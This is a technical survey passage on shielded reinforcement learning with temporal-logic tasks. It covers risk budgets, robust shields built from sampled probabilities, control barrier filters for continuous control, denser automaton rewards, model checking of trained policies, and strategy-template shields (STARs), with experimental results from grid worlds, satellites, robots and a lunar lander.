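The paper tests the shield in six environments with limits from 0.1% to 5%, including a Pac-Man maze whose safety model has over 100,000 states. The shielded agents met the limit throughout training and earned clearly more reward than agents trained with two standard methods for constrained learning. They usually learned slightly more slowly than unshielded agents, and much more slowly in two grids where the shortest path was too dangerous. All the tasks used ordinary rewards, such as points for reaching a cell or collecting coins, so the experiments don't cover endless liveness tasks.

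The limit on the probability of a violation applies to each episode separately. With a limit of 5%, 10,000 training episodes could include about 500 violations, whereas an exact shield would allow none. An engineer who trains on a real robot may therefore want a much lower limit during training than afterwards.

The shield excludes no policy that meets the limit, so it also preserves the best chance of completing a liveness task. However, the budget can be any real number between β(s) and 1, so the shielded MDP has infinitely many states, and the convergence theorem for tabular Q-learning no longer applies. The theorems about liveness rewards also no longer apply, because they rely on a gap between the best policy and the next best, which may not exist when the budget is continuous.

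The engineer can make the problem finite by allowing only certain budgets, such as multiples of 0.01 and the value β(s) for each state s. The original shield also allows every choice in this smaller problem, so the policies still meet the limit. The agent can always continue, because it can take the safest action and set each new budget to β(s′). For each choice of budgets, the shield needs only finitely many random mixtures of actions, so the liveness theorems apply again. The coarser budgets may lower the chance of success, and the paper's theorems don't bound the loss. In the grid example, multiples of 0.1 would be enough.

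For an endless task in a finite MDP, a risk budget helps only until the agent settles in a safe accepting end component. None of the component's actions can cause a violation, so the agent needs no budget while it stays there. With a 10% limit, the patrol robot could cross the ledge once to reach the separate hall from the earlier example, but it could not cross the ledge on every round forever under any limit below 100%. An engineer who knows the safe accepting end components can therefore switch to an exact shield as soon as the agent enters one of these components.

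### Estimating the risks from samples

Building an exact shield requires knowing only which transitions are possible, whereas enforcing a risk budget also requires their probabilities. Estimates of these probabilities from data may be wrong. If a robot has taken an action 300 times without a crash, the simple estimate of the risk is 0, but the true risk could still be above 1%.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimate with an interval that contains the true probability with high confidence. The shield then requires the budget to be enough even for the worst probabilities in these intervals. If all the intervals are correct, every policy under the shield meets the limit in the real environment.

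The intervals can be wide because they must all be correct at once. For 1,000 possible transitions and an overall confidence of 95%, the paper's formula gives an upper bound of about 3.5% on the probability of a crash that has not occurred in 300 attempts. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 10,600 attempts without a crash. If the possible transitions are also unknown, the engineer has to assume a minimum probability for each transition, since no number of samples can rule out a rarer one.

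The experiments used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action, at an overall confidence of 95%. Shields based on simple estimates often broke the safety limit at small and moderate sample sizes, although their agents earned high rewards. The robust shields met the limit in the tests. With few samples, they were very conservative, and in one Pac-Man environment the intervals were at first too wide for any shield to exist. With more samples, their agents earned rewards close to those earned with a shield built from the true probabilities.

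The samples came from a simulator, where dangerous actions do no harm. Collecting them on a real robot would mean taking those actions before any shield exists.

The robust shield also has a continuous budget, so its shielded problem is not a finite MDP either. The engineer could limit the budgets to a finite list in the same way. One of the paper's theorems also covers undiscounted total rewards, as long as the total is bounded, which brings the method closer to liveness tasks. The version of Hahn and colleagues' 2020 scheme without an end state has this property. The theorem shows that the shield permits a nearly optimal policy, but not that a learner will find it.

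The same approach can handle nested probability limits. *SC2* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli) tests a rule under which the agent must, with probability at least 0.9, always remain in states from which its chance of staying safe forever is at least 0.6. Such a rule could describe a robot that should rarely need a human to take over. The shield keeps a separate number for each probability in the rule and preserves the best discounted reward, but these numbers are continuous too.

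### Which aim suits which user

Putting safety first suits a user who would not accept a violation in return for any number of completed tasks, such as the operator of a robot that works close to people. It is also the easiest aim to guarantee. An exact shield needs no probabilities, prevents violations during training and leaves a finite MDP. If no policy is completely safe, the engineer can use Bozkurt and colleagues' algorithm in simulation to find the safest ones. This aim is hardest to justify when the remaining risk is tiny and avoiding it makes the task nearly impossible.

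Maximizing both together suits a user who loses about as much from a violation as from an unfinished task. The operator of a cheap, uncrewed probe may not care whether it crashes or gets stuck, because either one ends the mission. Training should take place in simulation, because nothing protects the agent while it learns. If a violation is several times as bad as an unfinished task, maximizing both together can produce the wrong policy, as it does in the grid.

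A risk limit suits a user who can't avoid all risk but can say how much is acceptable, such as a drone operator who must keep the probability of a collision below a figure set by a regulator. The user needs reliable probabilities, or enough samples to bound them, and must state whether the limit applies to a flight, a year or the drone's whole life. A budget shield can then enforce the limit, and the liveness theorems apply again if the list of budgets is finite. If the user can't supply the probabilities, an exact shield is the better choice, provided the task is still possible under it.

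## What happens with neural networks and continuous control

Q-learning with a table needs a value estimate for every pair of state and action. A spacecraft or a robot arm has continuous positions and speeds, so no table can list all its states. Engineers instead train a neural network that computes the estimates, or the action itself, from what the agent observes. The shield's guarantee still holds with a neural network, but the convergence proof for the liveness part no longer applies.

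### Which guarantees survive

A shield checks an action the same way whether it comes from a table or a neural network. Oh and colleagues prove that shielding also works with continuous states and actions. No learning algorithm can cause a violation if training starts in the safety winning region and the safety filter, the counterpart of a shield for continuous systems, is exact. Their convergence result covers only algorithms that already converge on ordinary MDPs.

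Tabular Q-learning meets this condition in finite MDPs. The proof relies on each update changing a single table entry, but changing a network's weights alters its estimates for many states at once, so an update that corrects one estimate can make others worse. Cai and Vasile prove that the optimal policy under their rewards has the highest satisfaction probability, but concede that training a network for a limited number of episodes may produce a worse policy.

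| Guarantee | Table, finite MDP | Network, finite MDP | Network, continuous states |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact shield prevents every violation | proved | proved | proved |
| The highest return gives the highest satisfaction probability | proved for suitable rewards | proved for suitable rewards | the finite-MDP proofs do not apply |
| Training finds the highest return | proved | no general proof | no general proof |

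The second row concerns the MDP and its rewards, so it applies to any kind of learner. With continuous states, however, the gap between the best policy and the next best may vanish, as it can with continuous risk budgets. Engineers therefore have to rely on experiments for the liveness part.

### Building a shield for continuous states

One approach is to divide the continuous states into cells. *Shielded Deep Reinforcement Learning for Complex Spacecraft Tasking* (Reed, Schaub and Lahijanian, 2024) does this for a simulated satellite that photographs the Earth. Its battery must never fall below 20%, and its reaction wheels, which turn the satellite, must never exceed 80% of their top speed. The shield's model has 100 cells and covers only the battery, the wheels and the satellite's rotation. To estimate the transition probabilities, the researchers ran a physics simulator 10,000 times for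 each cell and action.

An exact shield allowed no action in this model, so Reed and colleagues accepted a risk of up to 5% and tried three designs. The first checks only the next step. The second also requires the next state to have an allowed action. The third requires that the satellite can still keep its risk within a limit over a longer horizon. A 5% risk at each of 90 steps could produce a total risk of 99%, but the satellites violated the safety rule in at most 1.2% of shielded runs. The shields were probably stricter than necessary, as Reed and colleagues suspect. The risk budgets of 2025 limit the total risk directly.

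Another approach avoids cells altogether. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a control barrier function h measures how far a state x is from danger. It is positive inside the safe set and zero at the edge. If the system moves according to dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the control input, the filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The margin h may shrink, but more and more slowly near the edge, where it can't shrink at all. If the network's action breaks this condition, the filter executes the closest action that meets it.

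Suppose a robot is h metres from a wall and the network controls its speed u towards the wall. Then dh/dt = −u, and with α(h) = h the condition becomes u ≤ h. The robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second when it is 2 metres away, but only at up to 0.5 metres per second when it is half a metre away. If the charger is behind the wall and the robot heads straight for it, the filter slows the robot almost to a stop. The robot is safe but never charges, so it still has to learn from the rewards to go around the wall.

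If the network controls acceleration instead, its action doesn't affect dh/dt immediately. Cai and Vasile use an extended version, the exponential control barrier function, which also includes higher derivatives of h.

### Learning the dynamics during training

A barrier function needs a model of the motion. Cai and Vasile (2021) assume that the engineer knows f and g but not an additional disturbance. They learn this disturbance from the robot's measurements with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that attaches an uncertainty to each estimate. The filter then allows for every disturbance within a chosen interval for each state variable. If each of the n intervals misses the true disturbance with probability at most δ, the filter works with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ, which is about 96% for four variables and δ = 0.01.

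The filter can violate the barrier condition, at a large penalty, if no available action satisfies it. The calculation therefore always has a solution, but the guarantee is then only that the system stays within a set somewhat larger than the original safe set. In continuous control, an inaccurate model or the limits of the robot's motors can therefore make the shield's guarantee fail, although the learner can't.

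Cai and Vasile assume that the task and the safety rule do not conflict. They argue that every policy with the highest probability of satisfying both must be safe, which is true if that probability is 1. In the grid world with two routes, however, such a policy took the riskier upper route, which a barrier filter would have blocked.

Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, extend barrier functions to visits with deadlines. They write tasks in signal temporal logic, which adds time limits to the temporal operators and applies them to continuous measurements. For a single visit, their barrier function is the time left minus the longest time the trip could take:

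b = τ − (D + v · τ) / (u_max − d_max)

Here τ is the time left, D the current distance to the target, v the target's top speed, u_max the robot's top speed and d_max the largest disturbance. Suppose the target is a charger on a vehicle 30 metres away with a top speed of 0.5 metres per second. The robot's top speed is 2 metres per second, and the disturbance is at most 0.5 metres per second. With 40 seconds left, b = 40 − 50/1.5, or about 6.7 seconds. The robot can explore for that long before the filter has to send it to the charger.

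Because the filter enforces the visits, the reward can be designed for another goal, such as saving energy. However, the robot must be able to move immediately in any direction, and the visits must have deadlines. The method therefore doesn't replace liveness rewards for a task such as "charge infinitely often", which has no deadline.

### When a shield speeds up learning

A shield helps most when accidents would otherwise end nearly every episode before the agent reaches a reward. In a 2023 AAAI paper, Carr and colleagues trained agents in six grid worlds where the agent couldn't observe the full state. The shield tracked every state the agent might be in and allowed an action only if, in all of those states, it was safe and kept the target reachable. The rewards were hand-written and given mostly for reaching the target.

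In a world with hidden obstacles, an agent that chose actions at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield, a random agent couldn't crash and reached the goal after about 47 steps. The shielded learner therefore encountered the reward far more often from the start. In another world, the unshielded learner settled in a corner that moving robots couldn't reach and averaged a reward of −100, although the best policy earned 991.

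The effect was much smaller in a third world, where the agent had to avoid a pursuer. The shield rarely restricted the agent, and the actions it blocked had only a tiny chance of causing a collision. It also did not shorten the route to the reward. A random agent reached the goal in about 1% of episodes without the shield and 8% with it.

The network's inputs also affect how quickly it learns. In the world with obstacles, even the shielded learner needed about 2,000 episodes to learn to interpret its raw observations. It learned much faster when it also received the set of possible states that the shield was tracking.

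*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* has since made such experiments simpler to set up, although its shields need an explicit model and so only suit small state spaces. Its first test is a slippery path beside lava, where each slip has a probability of 0.1. Reaching the goal earns 1 point and falling into the lava loses 1. The researchers compared ordinary PPO with masked PPO at risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, averaging over five runs. At both thresholds, masked PPO earned high rewards early in training with only a few violations.

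In the second test, the agent must avoid a patrolling adversary, and each step costs 0.01 points. With a threshold of 0, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary, and its reward stayed low. The adversary makes accidents common, so this result fits the pattern in Carr and colleagues' experiments.

### When the network relies on the shield

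The spacecraft experiments give the opposite result. In the harder of two tasks, the satellite had to take at least five sharp images, alternating between two camera modes, within 90 actions or about three orbits. Reed and colleagues trained small networks with PPO for 460,000 steps and tested each one in 1,000 simulated runs. They varied whether the reward automaton included the safety rule, whether a post-shield was active during training, and whether it was active during the test. These are the results for the shield that looks two steps ahead:

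| Reward automaton | Shield in training | Shield in test | Task completed | Safety rule violated | Corrections per successful run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| task only | no | no | 92.7% | 55.3% | none |
| task and safety | no | no | 90.9% | 11.7% | none |
| task only | no | yes | 82.0% | 0.6% | 13.2 |
| task and safety | no | yes | 86.2% | 0.9% | 3.9 |
| task only | yes | yes | 61.6% | 1.0% | 41.4 |
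| task and safety | yes | yes | 72.6% | 1.2% | 47.1 |

Training with the shield made the satellite less successful because the network learned to rely on the shield's corrections. The shield replaced about half of the network's actions. These replacements carried no penalty, so unsafe choices could look as good as safe ones.

This doesn't contradict the theorem of Oh and colleagues, which applies to exact filters and learners that converge. The satellite's shield was inexact, and its training was short. In Oh and colleagues' tests on Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks, filtered agents had no violations during training and ended with at least as much reward as unfiltered ones.

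Including the safety rule in the reward automaton helped in every shielded comparison. This is a stronger reason to keep the whole formula than the argument that the automaton can detect a failed shield. For the satellite, the best compromise was to train on the whole formula without a shield and add the shield afterwards. But the network learned the safety rule by breaking it, so this approach is suitable only for training in simulation.

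Cai and Vasile found a similar problem with barrier filters. If the filter corrects each action without giving the network feedback, the network can't learn what was wrong with its choice, and its policy can stay near the edge of the safe set. They therefore treat each correction as a violation. The robot still executes the safe action, but the learner stores the action it originally chose, along with a penalty proportional to the correction and a move to the automaton's unsafe state.

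The experiments used a cart balancing a pole, a pendulum and two car-like robots, with errors of 25% to 40% in the physical constants. One car had to visit ten sites around a Martian crater in order, return to the start and repeat the tour forever. With these penalties, the corrections shrank sharply during training. On the cart, the shielded learner with the penalties completed the task as well as the unshielded one, while a filter without them impaired learning. However, a barrier function that is too cautious will also teach the network to avoid safe actions.

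The filter also takes computing time because it solves an optimisation problem at every step. Training for the endless Mars tour took 40.4 hours with the filter and penalties and 22.7 hours without them.

Carr and colleagues tested how well a network remembers what the shield taught it. They trained for 1,000 episodes with the shield, then switched it off either at once or gradually, by applying it with a falling probability. The table gives the number of episodes with a violation, averaged over the six worlds, for REINFORCE, a basic algorithm for training policy networks. Training lasted 5,000 episodes:

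| Setting | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden switch-off | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual switch-off | 27 | 5 |

With the gradual method, the shield blocks most unsafe choices but lets a few through so that the network can learn from their consequences. This works very well, but five violations are too many if each one could destroy a robot.

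### Making automaton rewards denser

An automaton for taking five images in a row gives no reward until the fifth image, which an untrained satellite will rarely reach. Reed and colleagues therefore add a small reward for every change of automaton state. They tested this without a shield, using a seven-state automaton that covered both the task and the safety rule. The satellite was lost in 38.9% of runs with the original reward and 1.4% with the denser one, so the safety rule alone was not enough to teach survival when rewards were rare.

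The denser reward no longer measures the satisfaction probability, because an agent can earn part of it without finishing the task. The automaton also restarts after each success, so the return favours completing the task often. In Reed and colleagues' experiments, higher returns still went with higher success rates, but this is not guaranteed in general.

Potential-based shaping can add intermediate rewards without changing the best policy. The engineer assigns a potential Φ(x) to each product state and replaces the reward R with

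R′ = R + γΦ(x′) − Φ(x)

Over an infinite run, the additions cancel except for −Φ(x₀), which is the same for every policy. Suppose each image raises the potential by 0.2, the failed state has potential 0, and γ is close to 1. An agent that takes three images receives about 0.6 early, but loses it if it then fails.

Cai and Vasile use this formula with a changing potential. An automaton state has a positive potential until the learner visits it, and then zero for the rest of the round. The learner therefore never loses the bonus it gained, and the theorem they cite, which is about fixed potentials, does not cover this case. The bonuses from a single unfinished round become negligible as the discount approaches 1. But a successful policy collects them again in every round, so a policy that passes through more automaton states can score higher than a more reliable one. This should not matter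 for the Mars tour, because every successful round visits the same sites in the same order.

Cai and Vasile also train a separate pair of networks for each automaton state, so each pair learns only one stage of the task. This worked better than a single pair on the longer endless tasks. But if the goals can be visited in any order, the learner may settle on a poor order.

A third method, hindsight experience replay, keeps the task reward unchanged and reuses failed attempts. The network receives the current goal as an input. If a robot aims for one place and ends up in another, the learner also stores the attempt as a success at reaching the second place. Manganaris and colleagues apply this to the subgoals of a temporal-logic task. On their tasks that don't repeat forever, the success rate averaged 91.5% with this method and 12.9% without it. The method requires goals that are places or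 other measurable states, so it would be hard to use for a goal such as "serve every request".

Hand-written dense rewards are riskier. In experiments by Carr and colleagues, they sped up learning in the first 1,000 episodes but could lower final performance, and they seemed to lead unshielded agents to take risks. Adding the shield improved the return with either reward, and by more than the denser reward did alone.

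### Learning the safety constraint instead

Automaton Constrained Q-Learning (Manganaris et al., 2025) uses a learned safety estimate instead of a shield and needs no model of the environment. For each automaton state, it extracts the subgoals that would advance the task and the conditions that would make it impossible. One network estimates the future reward, and a second estimates the smallest safety margin the robot will have at any later time. This margin is negative if the robot will break a rule. The robot chooses the action with the highest estimated reward among those with a positive safety estimate.

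The researchers compared this method with reward machines that stop an episode after a violation, and with the Logical Options Framework, which trains a separate policy for each subgoal and penalises violations. They used a simulated point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot, with five million training steps and five repetitions. The ranges below cover the three robots:

| Task | Automaton Constrained Q-Learning | Logical Options Framework | Reward machines |
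|---|---|---|---|
| Two goals in order, no obstacle | 84–100% | 91–99% | 0–1% |
| One goal, avoid an obstacle | 85–100% | 0–15% | 3–4% |
| Two goals repeatedly, avoid an obstacle | 63–83% | 0% | 0% |

The new method outperforms the Logical Options Framework mainly on tasks with obstacles. An important reason is that it measures safety by the smallest margin rather than the usual discounted sum of violations. Switching to the discounted sum reduced the average success rate on tasks with safety rules from 75.4% to 4.6%.

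They also trained a robot arm in simulation to reach three points in a cabinet without touching the walls or the table. It succeeded in all 16 simulated test runs, and the same policy then worked on a real arm. With only 16 runs, the failure rate in simulation could be as high as about 17%, at 95% confidence.

Manganaris and colleagues prove that their method converges to an optimal policy that respects the safety rules whenever such a policy exists, but only for finite MDPs. The guarantee applies only after convergence, so the agent can still break the rules during training. A shield prevents this but requires a model, which may not exist for a four-legged robot. Their method also excludes tasks that need a guessing automaton, such as "eventually stay in region c forever". For repeated goals, success in the experiments meant completing at least one safe round in 1,000 steps, so the results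 do not show whether the robots would continue indefinitely.

### Which experiments separate the shield from the reward

To find out what a shield contributes, researchers have to switch it on and off while keeping the reward the same. To find out what an automaton reward contributes, they have to change the reward while keeping the shield the same. The studies differ in how much of this they do:

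| Study | Reward | With and without a shield | Different rewards under the same shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reed and colleagues | automaton, task that finishes | yes | only with and without the safety rule |
| Cai and Vasile | automaton, endless and finishing tasks | yes | only with and without penalties for corrections |
| Carr and colleagues | hand-written | yes | yes, sparse and dense |
| *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* | hand-written | yes | no |
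| Manganaris and colleagues | automaton, endless and finishing tasks | no shield | no shield |

Reed and colleagues come closest to a full comparison, but they tested their denser reward only without a shield. Cai and Vasile's results for endless tasks show the effect of the shield and of the penalties for corrections, but not whether their automaton reward works better than a simpler one under the same shield. None of these studies trains a network on an endless task under all four combinations of sparse or dense automaton reward, with or without a shield. Such an experiment could show whether a shield makes dense rewards unnecessary or whether the network needs both.

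## Testing the trained policy and keeping it progressing

Training stops after finitely many steps, so the engineer has to evaluate the resulting policy. With a model of the environment, the engineer can calculate exactly how likely the policy is to complete the task. If the policy is safe but idle, a different kind of shield can make it progress without retraining.

### Calculating the satisfaction probability

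Once the policy and the shield are fixed, the agent has no choices left, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain, which has states and transition probabilities but no actions. The test has five steps:

1. Freeze the shield and the policy, including any random choices the policy will make in operation.
2. List every product state that the agent can reach, and calculate the transition probabilities between these states.
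3. Find the closed components of the chain. These are sets of states that a run can't leave and in which it can get from any state to any other.
4. Mark each closed component that contains an accepting state as accepting and the others as rejecting.
5. Solve a system of linear equations for the probability of reaching an accepting component from the start.

For step 2, let π(a | x) be the probability that the policy chooses action a in state x, and φ(x, a) the action that the shield then executes. The chain moves from x to x′ with probability

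P(x′ | x) = Σ π(a | x) · P(x′ | x, φ(x, a))

where the sum ranges over the actions a. Under a pre-shield, φ(x, a) is simply a.

A run reaches some closed component with probability 1 and then visits every state in that component infinitely often. Shao and Kwiatkowska prove that a run therefore succeeds with probability 1 once it is in an accepting component and with probability 0 once in a rejecting one.

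They use PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems, for most of this work. They write the environment and the learned policy as a PRISM model, and the program computes the exact probability that the policy satisfies the formula. In their view, earlier researchers made parameters hard to tune by judging policies only indirectly, through value estimates or rewards.

The engineer should give the model checker the whole formula, such as G ¬crash ∧ G F goal, not only the liveness part. The check then also exposes mistakes in the shield or the reward automaton, but not mistakes in the environment model if the shield and the model checker both use it.

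The result is easiest to interpret when compared with V, the best satisfaction probability possible in the shielded MDP, which the engineer computed before training. In the grid with two routes, V is 0.64 under an exact shield. If the trained policy reaches only 0.5, the shield is not the cause, and the learner needs more training or different parameters.

The same test works for a neural network in a finite environment, because a program can query the network in every reachable state. It doesn't work directly for continuous states.

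### What simulation can show

Without a model, the engineer has to test the policy by running it. A single run can prove that the policy is unsafe, because every safety violation occurs within a finite number of steps. If 1,000 independent runs of the same length contain no violation, the engineer can be 95% confident that the probability of a violation in a run of that length is below about 0.3%. This bound does not apply to longer runs.

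A finite run cannot show whether a policy satisfies a liveness property. Suppose the patrol robot docks by mistake with a probability of 0.0001 each time it chooses an action at the start. In about 90% of tests with 1,000 such choices, it patrols until the test ends, but it would eventually dock if it kept running, so its satisfaction probability is 0. Now suppose another robot keeps trying a detour that works once in 100,000 attempts. In 99% of tests with 1,000 attempts, it never reaches the goal, yet its satisfaction probability is 1.

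Knowing the size of the chain helps only a little. If a ten-state chain has a smallest transition probability of 0.1 and the goal is reachable from every state, the robot reaches the goal within nine steps with probability at least 0.1⁹. Even a billion steps without reaching the goal may therefore not be strong evidence that the robot is stuck.

A more useful test measures how often the robot reaches the goal within 100 steps from a given state. If this probability were at least 1% from every state the robot can reach, the robot would return to the goal infinitely often with probability 1, because each new stretch of 100 steps would give it another chance. Test runs should therefore start from many different states, including states that occur only after long operation. The robot could still get trapped in a state that the test misses.

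### Signs of trouble

Some problems show before the final test:

| Sign | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The return rises, but the satisfaction probability doesn't | The rewards favour frequent visits, or r is too large | Model-check policies saved during training, then retrain with a smaller r |
| The agent circles safely without reaching the goal | A tie between waiting and progress, or a trap | Look for a path from its closed component to an accepting end component of the shielded MDP |
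| The shield still intervenes often late in training | Blocked actions earn as much as their replacements, or the learner can't observe the shield's memory | Log the state, the chosen action and the executed action at every intervention |
| Results collapse without the shield | The learner never found out what the blocked actions do | Compare the satisfaction probability with and without the shield in the model |

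An agent that circles but still has a path to an accepting end component has learned a bad policy, which can still be corrected. If it has no such path, it is in a dead end like the dock, and only a shield built from the full winning region would have kept it out.

The intervention log can distinguish the two causes in the third row. If the shield blocks an action in some environment state on one visit and allows it on the next, the learner probably lacks information about the shield's memory. If the shield blocks the same action in the same state every time, training has probably given the learner no incentive to stop choosing it. The second case may be harmless, because the executed actions can be optimal even when the chosen ones aren't. The model check uses the executed actions, so it can determine whether the case is harmless.

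If the policy's performance collapses when it is tested without the shield, that matters only if the engineer planned to remove the shield. A robot trained with a mask has learned nothing about the ledge, so it may well choose the ledge once the shield is gone.

### Choosing only the best actions and never progressing

Suppose the patrol robot can also wait at the start. Waiting and taking the detour then both have a maximal satisfaction probability of 1. A robot that always waits chooses an action with the highest possible probability at every step, but it satisfies the task with probability 0. The value of 1 for waiting assumes that the robot eventually takes the detour, which this robot never does.

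Bozkurt and colleagues point out that choosing from the best actions is therefore necessary for a liveness task but not sufficient. Their remedy is to choose at random among the best actions, giving each a positive probability. Let V(x) be the highest satisfaction probability from state x. The remedy works for the following reasons:

- Some sequence of best actions can lead from any state with V above 0 to an accepting state. Otherwise, no policy could succeed from there, because an optimal policy uses only best actions.
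- The random policy eventually settles in a closed component. It keeps trying all the best actions there, so the component either contains an accepting state or has V = 0 throughout.
- If the component contains an accepting state, the run visits that state infinitely often and succeeds, so V = 1.
- A best action leaves V unchanged on average. The probability of ending where V = 1 is therefore equal to V at the start.

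The random policy thus achieves the highest satisfaction probability, even when that probability is below 1. It never docks, because docking has a value of 0 and isn't among the best actions.

The remedy can be slow. If the patrol robot waited by default and chose at random with probability 0.05, the final setting in the grid experiment, it would try the detour on 2.5% of its steps at the start. The detour works half the time, so the robot would need about 80 steps to reach the goal, compared with two if it always took the detour. An engineer who knows the transition graph can avoid the delay by choosing one of the best actions that starts a shortest path to the next accepting state.

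### Why exploration keeps the agent moving

Exploration can have the same effect as the deliberate random choices. Under a shield built from the full winning region, an ε-greedy agent has a probability of at least some c > 0 of following a path of allowed actions to the goal by chance in any N steps, where N is the number of states. The probability that it fails in k consecutive stretches of N steps is at most (1 − c)ᵏ, which approaches 0 as k grows. The agent is still in the winning region after it reaches the goal, so the same argument applies again, and it visits the goal infinitely often with probability 1.

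A safety shield doesn't give this guarantee, because the exploring agent will also try the dock. The table shows the satisfaction probability for the patrol robot with the extra action "wait":

| Policy | Safety shield | Shield from the full winning region |
|---|---|---|
| Always waits | 0 | 0 |
| Prefers waiting, sometimes explores | 0 | 1 |
| Always takes the detour | 1 | 1 |
| Prefers the detour, sometimes explores | 0 | 1 |

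An engineer with only a safety shield should switch off exploration before putting the policy into operation. If the shield is computed from the full winning region, though, leaving some exploration on protects against a policy that stays idle.

When exploration stops, c falls to 0 and the argument fails. If exploration fades gradually, the result depends on how fast it fades. Suppose the robot prefers to wait and explores at its t-th choice with probability 1/t. These probabilities add up to infinity, so it tries the detour infinitely often. With 1/t², the sum is finite, so with probability 1 the robot eventually stops trying the detour. If the only path to the goal needed two exploratory actions in a row, even 1/t would fade too fast.

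If the engineer can't rely on the agent to keep exploring, the shield has to force some actions.

### Strategy templates

A shield that forces one fixed route to the goal would override the policy more than necessary. Anand and colleagues avoid this with strategy templates, which describe many successful strategies at once through three kinds of local rules:

- The agent must never take an unsafe action.
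- The agent may take a co-live action only finitely often.
- If the agent is infinitely often in a state where a live group offers an action, it must take actions from that group infinitely often.

For the patrol robot, "ledge" and "dock" are unsafe, and "detour" forms a live group. The robot may wait for any length of time, provided it always tries the detour again at some point. For the task F G c, the actions that leave region c could be co-live.

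An algorithm computes the template from the transition graph of the product, without rewards or exact probabilities. If it treats random transitions as an opponent's moves, every run that follows the template succeeds. If it treats them as random, runs that follow the template succeed with probability 1. The patrol robot needs the second version because its winning region against an opponent is empty. In the worst case, computing a template takes no longer than computing a single strategy by the usual method.

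### How STARs change the policy

Anand and colleagues turn templates into post-shields called STARs, short for Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shields. The trained policy must give a probability μ(a) to each action a. At every step, the shield changes these numbers:

| Type of action | New weight |
|---|---|
| unsafe | 0 |
| co-live | μ(a) − η · (times the agent has taken a) |
| in a live group | μ(a) + η · (visits to the group's states since the agent last took one of its actions) |
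| any other | μ(a) |

The enforcement parameter η, which Anand and colleagues write as γ, sets how strongly the shield intervenes. The shield sets negative weights to 0 and scales the rest to sum to 1. It then removes every action whose probability is at most a small threshold θ and rescales the remaining probabilities.

Suppose the trained policy at the start waits with probability 0.96, takes the detour with probability 0.02, and takes the dock and the ledge with probability 0.01 each. The shield removes the last two. With θ = 0.05, the probability of the detour develops as follows:

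| Waits in a row so far | η = 0.1 | η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 0.35 |
| 183 | 1 | 0.66 |

At η = 0.1, the robot has only about a 2% chance of waiting ten times in a row, compared with 60% at η = 0.01. After 183 waits, the probability of waiting falls below the 0.05 threshold, so the robot is certain to try the detour. Once it does, the counter returns to zero, even if the attempt fails.

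The counter for a co-live action never resets. If a robot leaves region c with probability 0.3 and η is 0.1, the shield permanently blocks this action after the robot has taken it three times.

If the trained policy gives probability 1 to an unsafe action, all the weights become 0. Anand and colleagues fix this by first adding a small number to every action's probability. The threshold must be smaller than 1 divided by the number of actions, or it could remove every action when all are equally likely.

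The counters are part of the shield's memory, so the state must include them when model checking the shielded policy. In this example, the counter needs only the values 0 to 183, which keeps the Markov chain finite.

### What the theorems guarantee

The AAMAS 2026 version of the paper contains five main theorems, which Anand and colleagues prove for suitable values of η and θ:

| Guarantee | Condition |
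|---|---|
| The shielded run completes the whole task, with certainty or with probability 1 | The run starts in the winning region |
| Any finite history that can still lead to success becomes at most slightly less likely | The engineer fixes the length of the history first |
| The average cost of changing the policy's choices is as small as desired | The template contains only live groups |
| The discounted or average reward falls by as little as desired | Every state is in the winning region; for the average reward, the MDP must also be a good end component |
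| The agent spends at least a chosen share of its steps in accepting states, up to 1 divided by the number of states | The template treats chance as an opponent |

The first guarantee holds for every positive η, so weak and strong pushes are equally correct in the long run, but they differ in how soon the agent reaches its goal.

The conditions on reward depend on whether it is discounted or averaged. A discounted reward comes mostly from the early steps, so a shield with a small η can leave those steps almost unchanged and enforce the task later. An average reward depends on the whole infinite run, so the agent has to alternate forever between earning reward and visiting the goal, which is impossible if a one-way door separates the two. In a good end component, the agent can get from any state to any other and can always reach an accepting state again. If a trip to the goal and back takes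 ten unrewarded steps and the agent makes it once every 1,000 steps, it loses about 1% of its reward.

The theorems establish that suitable parameters exist but give no formula for them. The reward guarantee requires a small η, while the frequency guarantee requires a large one, and no theorem establishes both guarantees together. The engineer therefore has to find a compromise by experiment.

In a good end component, a policy that gives every action a positive probability completes the task with probability 1 even without a shield. However, such a policy may visit the goal extremely rarely, as Anand and colleagues note, so the shield is useful there because it makes the policy reach the goal faster.

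### Experiments with STARs

The first experiment used 383 random grids with sides of 5 to 13 cells. A robot followed a policy trained only for average reward, while the shield had to make it visit a goal region infinitely often. The goal was far from the rewards in 189 grids and close to them in 194. Over 100,000 steps, a larger η led to more visits and less reward, and the trade-off was steeper when the goal was far away.

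Anand and colleagues compared the shield with simply adding random noise to the policy. For a similar reward, the shielded robot visited the goal much more often. The noisy robot wandered around the whole grid and reached the goal by accident, and more noise couldn't raise its visits above a very low level. The random remedy for idle policies has the same weakness.

The second experiment tested scalability in Overcooked-AI, a game in which two agents cook together. The shield had to keep them producing soups that followed an additional recipe. The game graphs had between 68,000 and 2.2 million states, and computing a shield took about an hour.

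In the third, a simulated lunar lander had to touch down on a randomly placed pad. PPO had trained it for 50,000 steps to land safely anywhere. The shield's model was a 60-by-60 grid of positions that ignored the lander's speed and angle, and assumed that each action moves the lander by one cell. The results come from 200 random starts:

| Shield | Landed on the pad | Average steps to land there |
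|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5% | 5,868 |
| Safety only | 31% | 8,082 |
| STARs | 87% | 4,650 |

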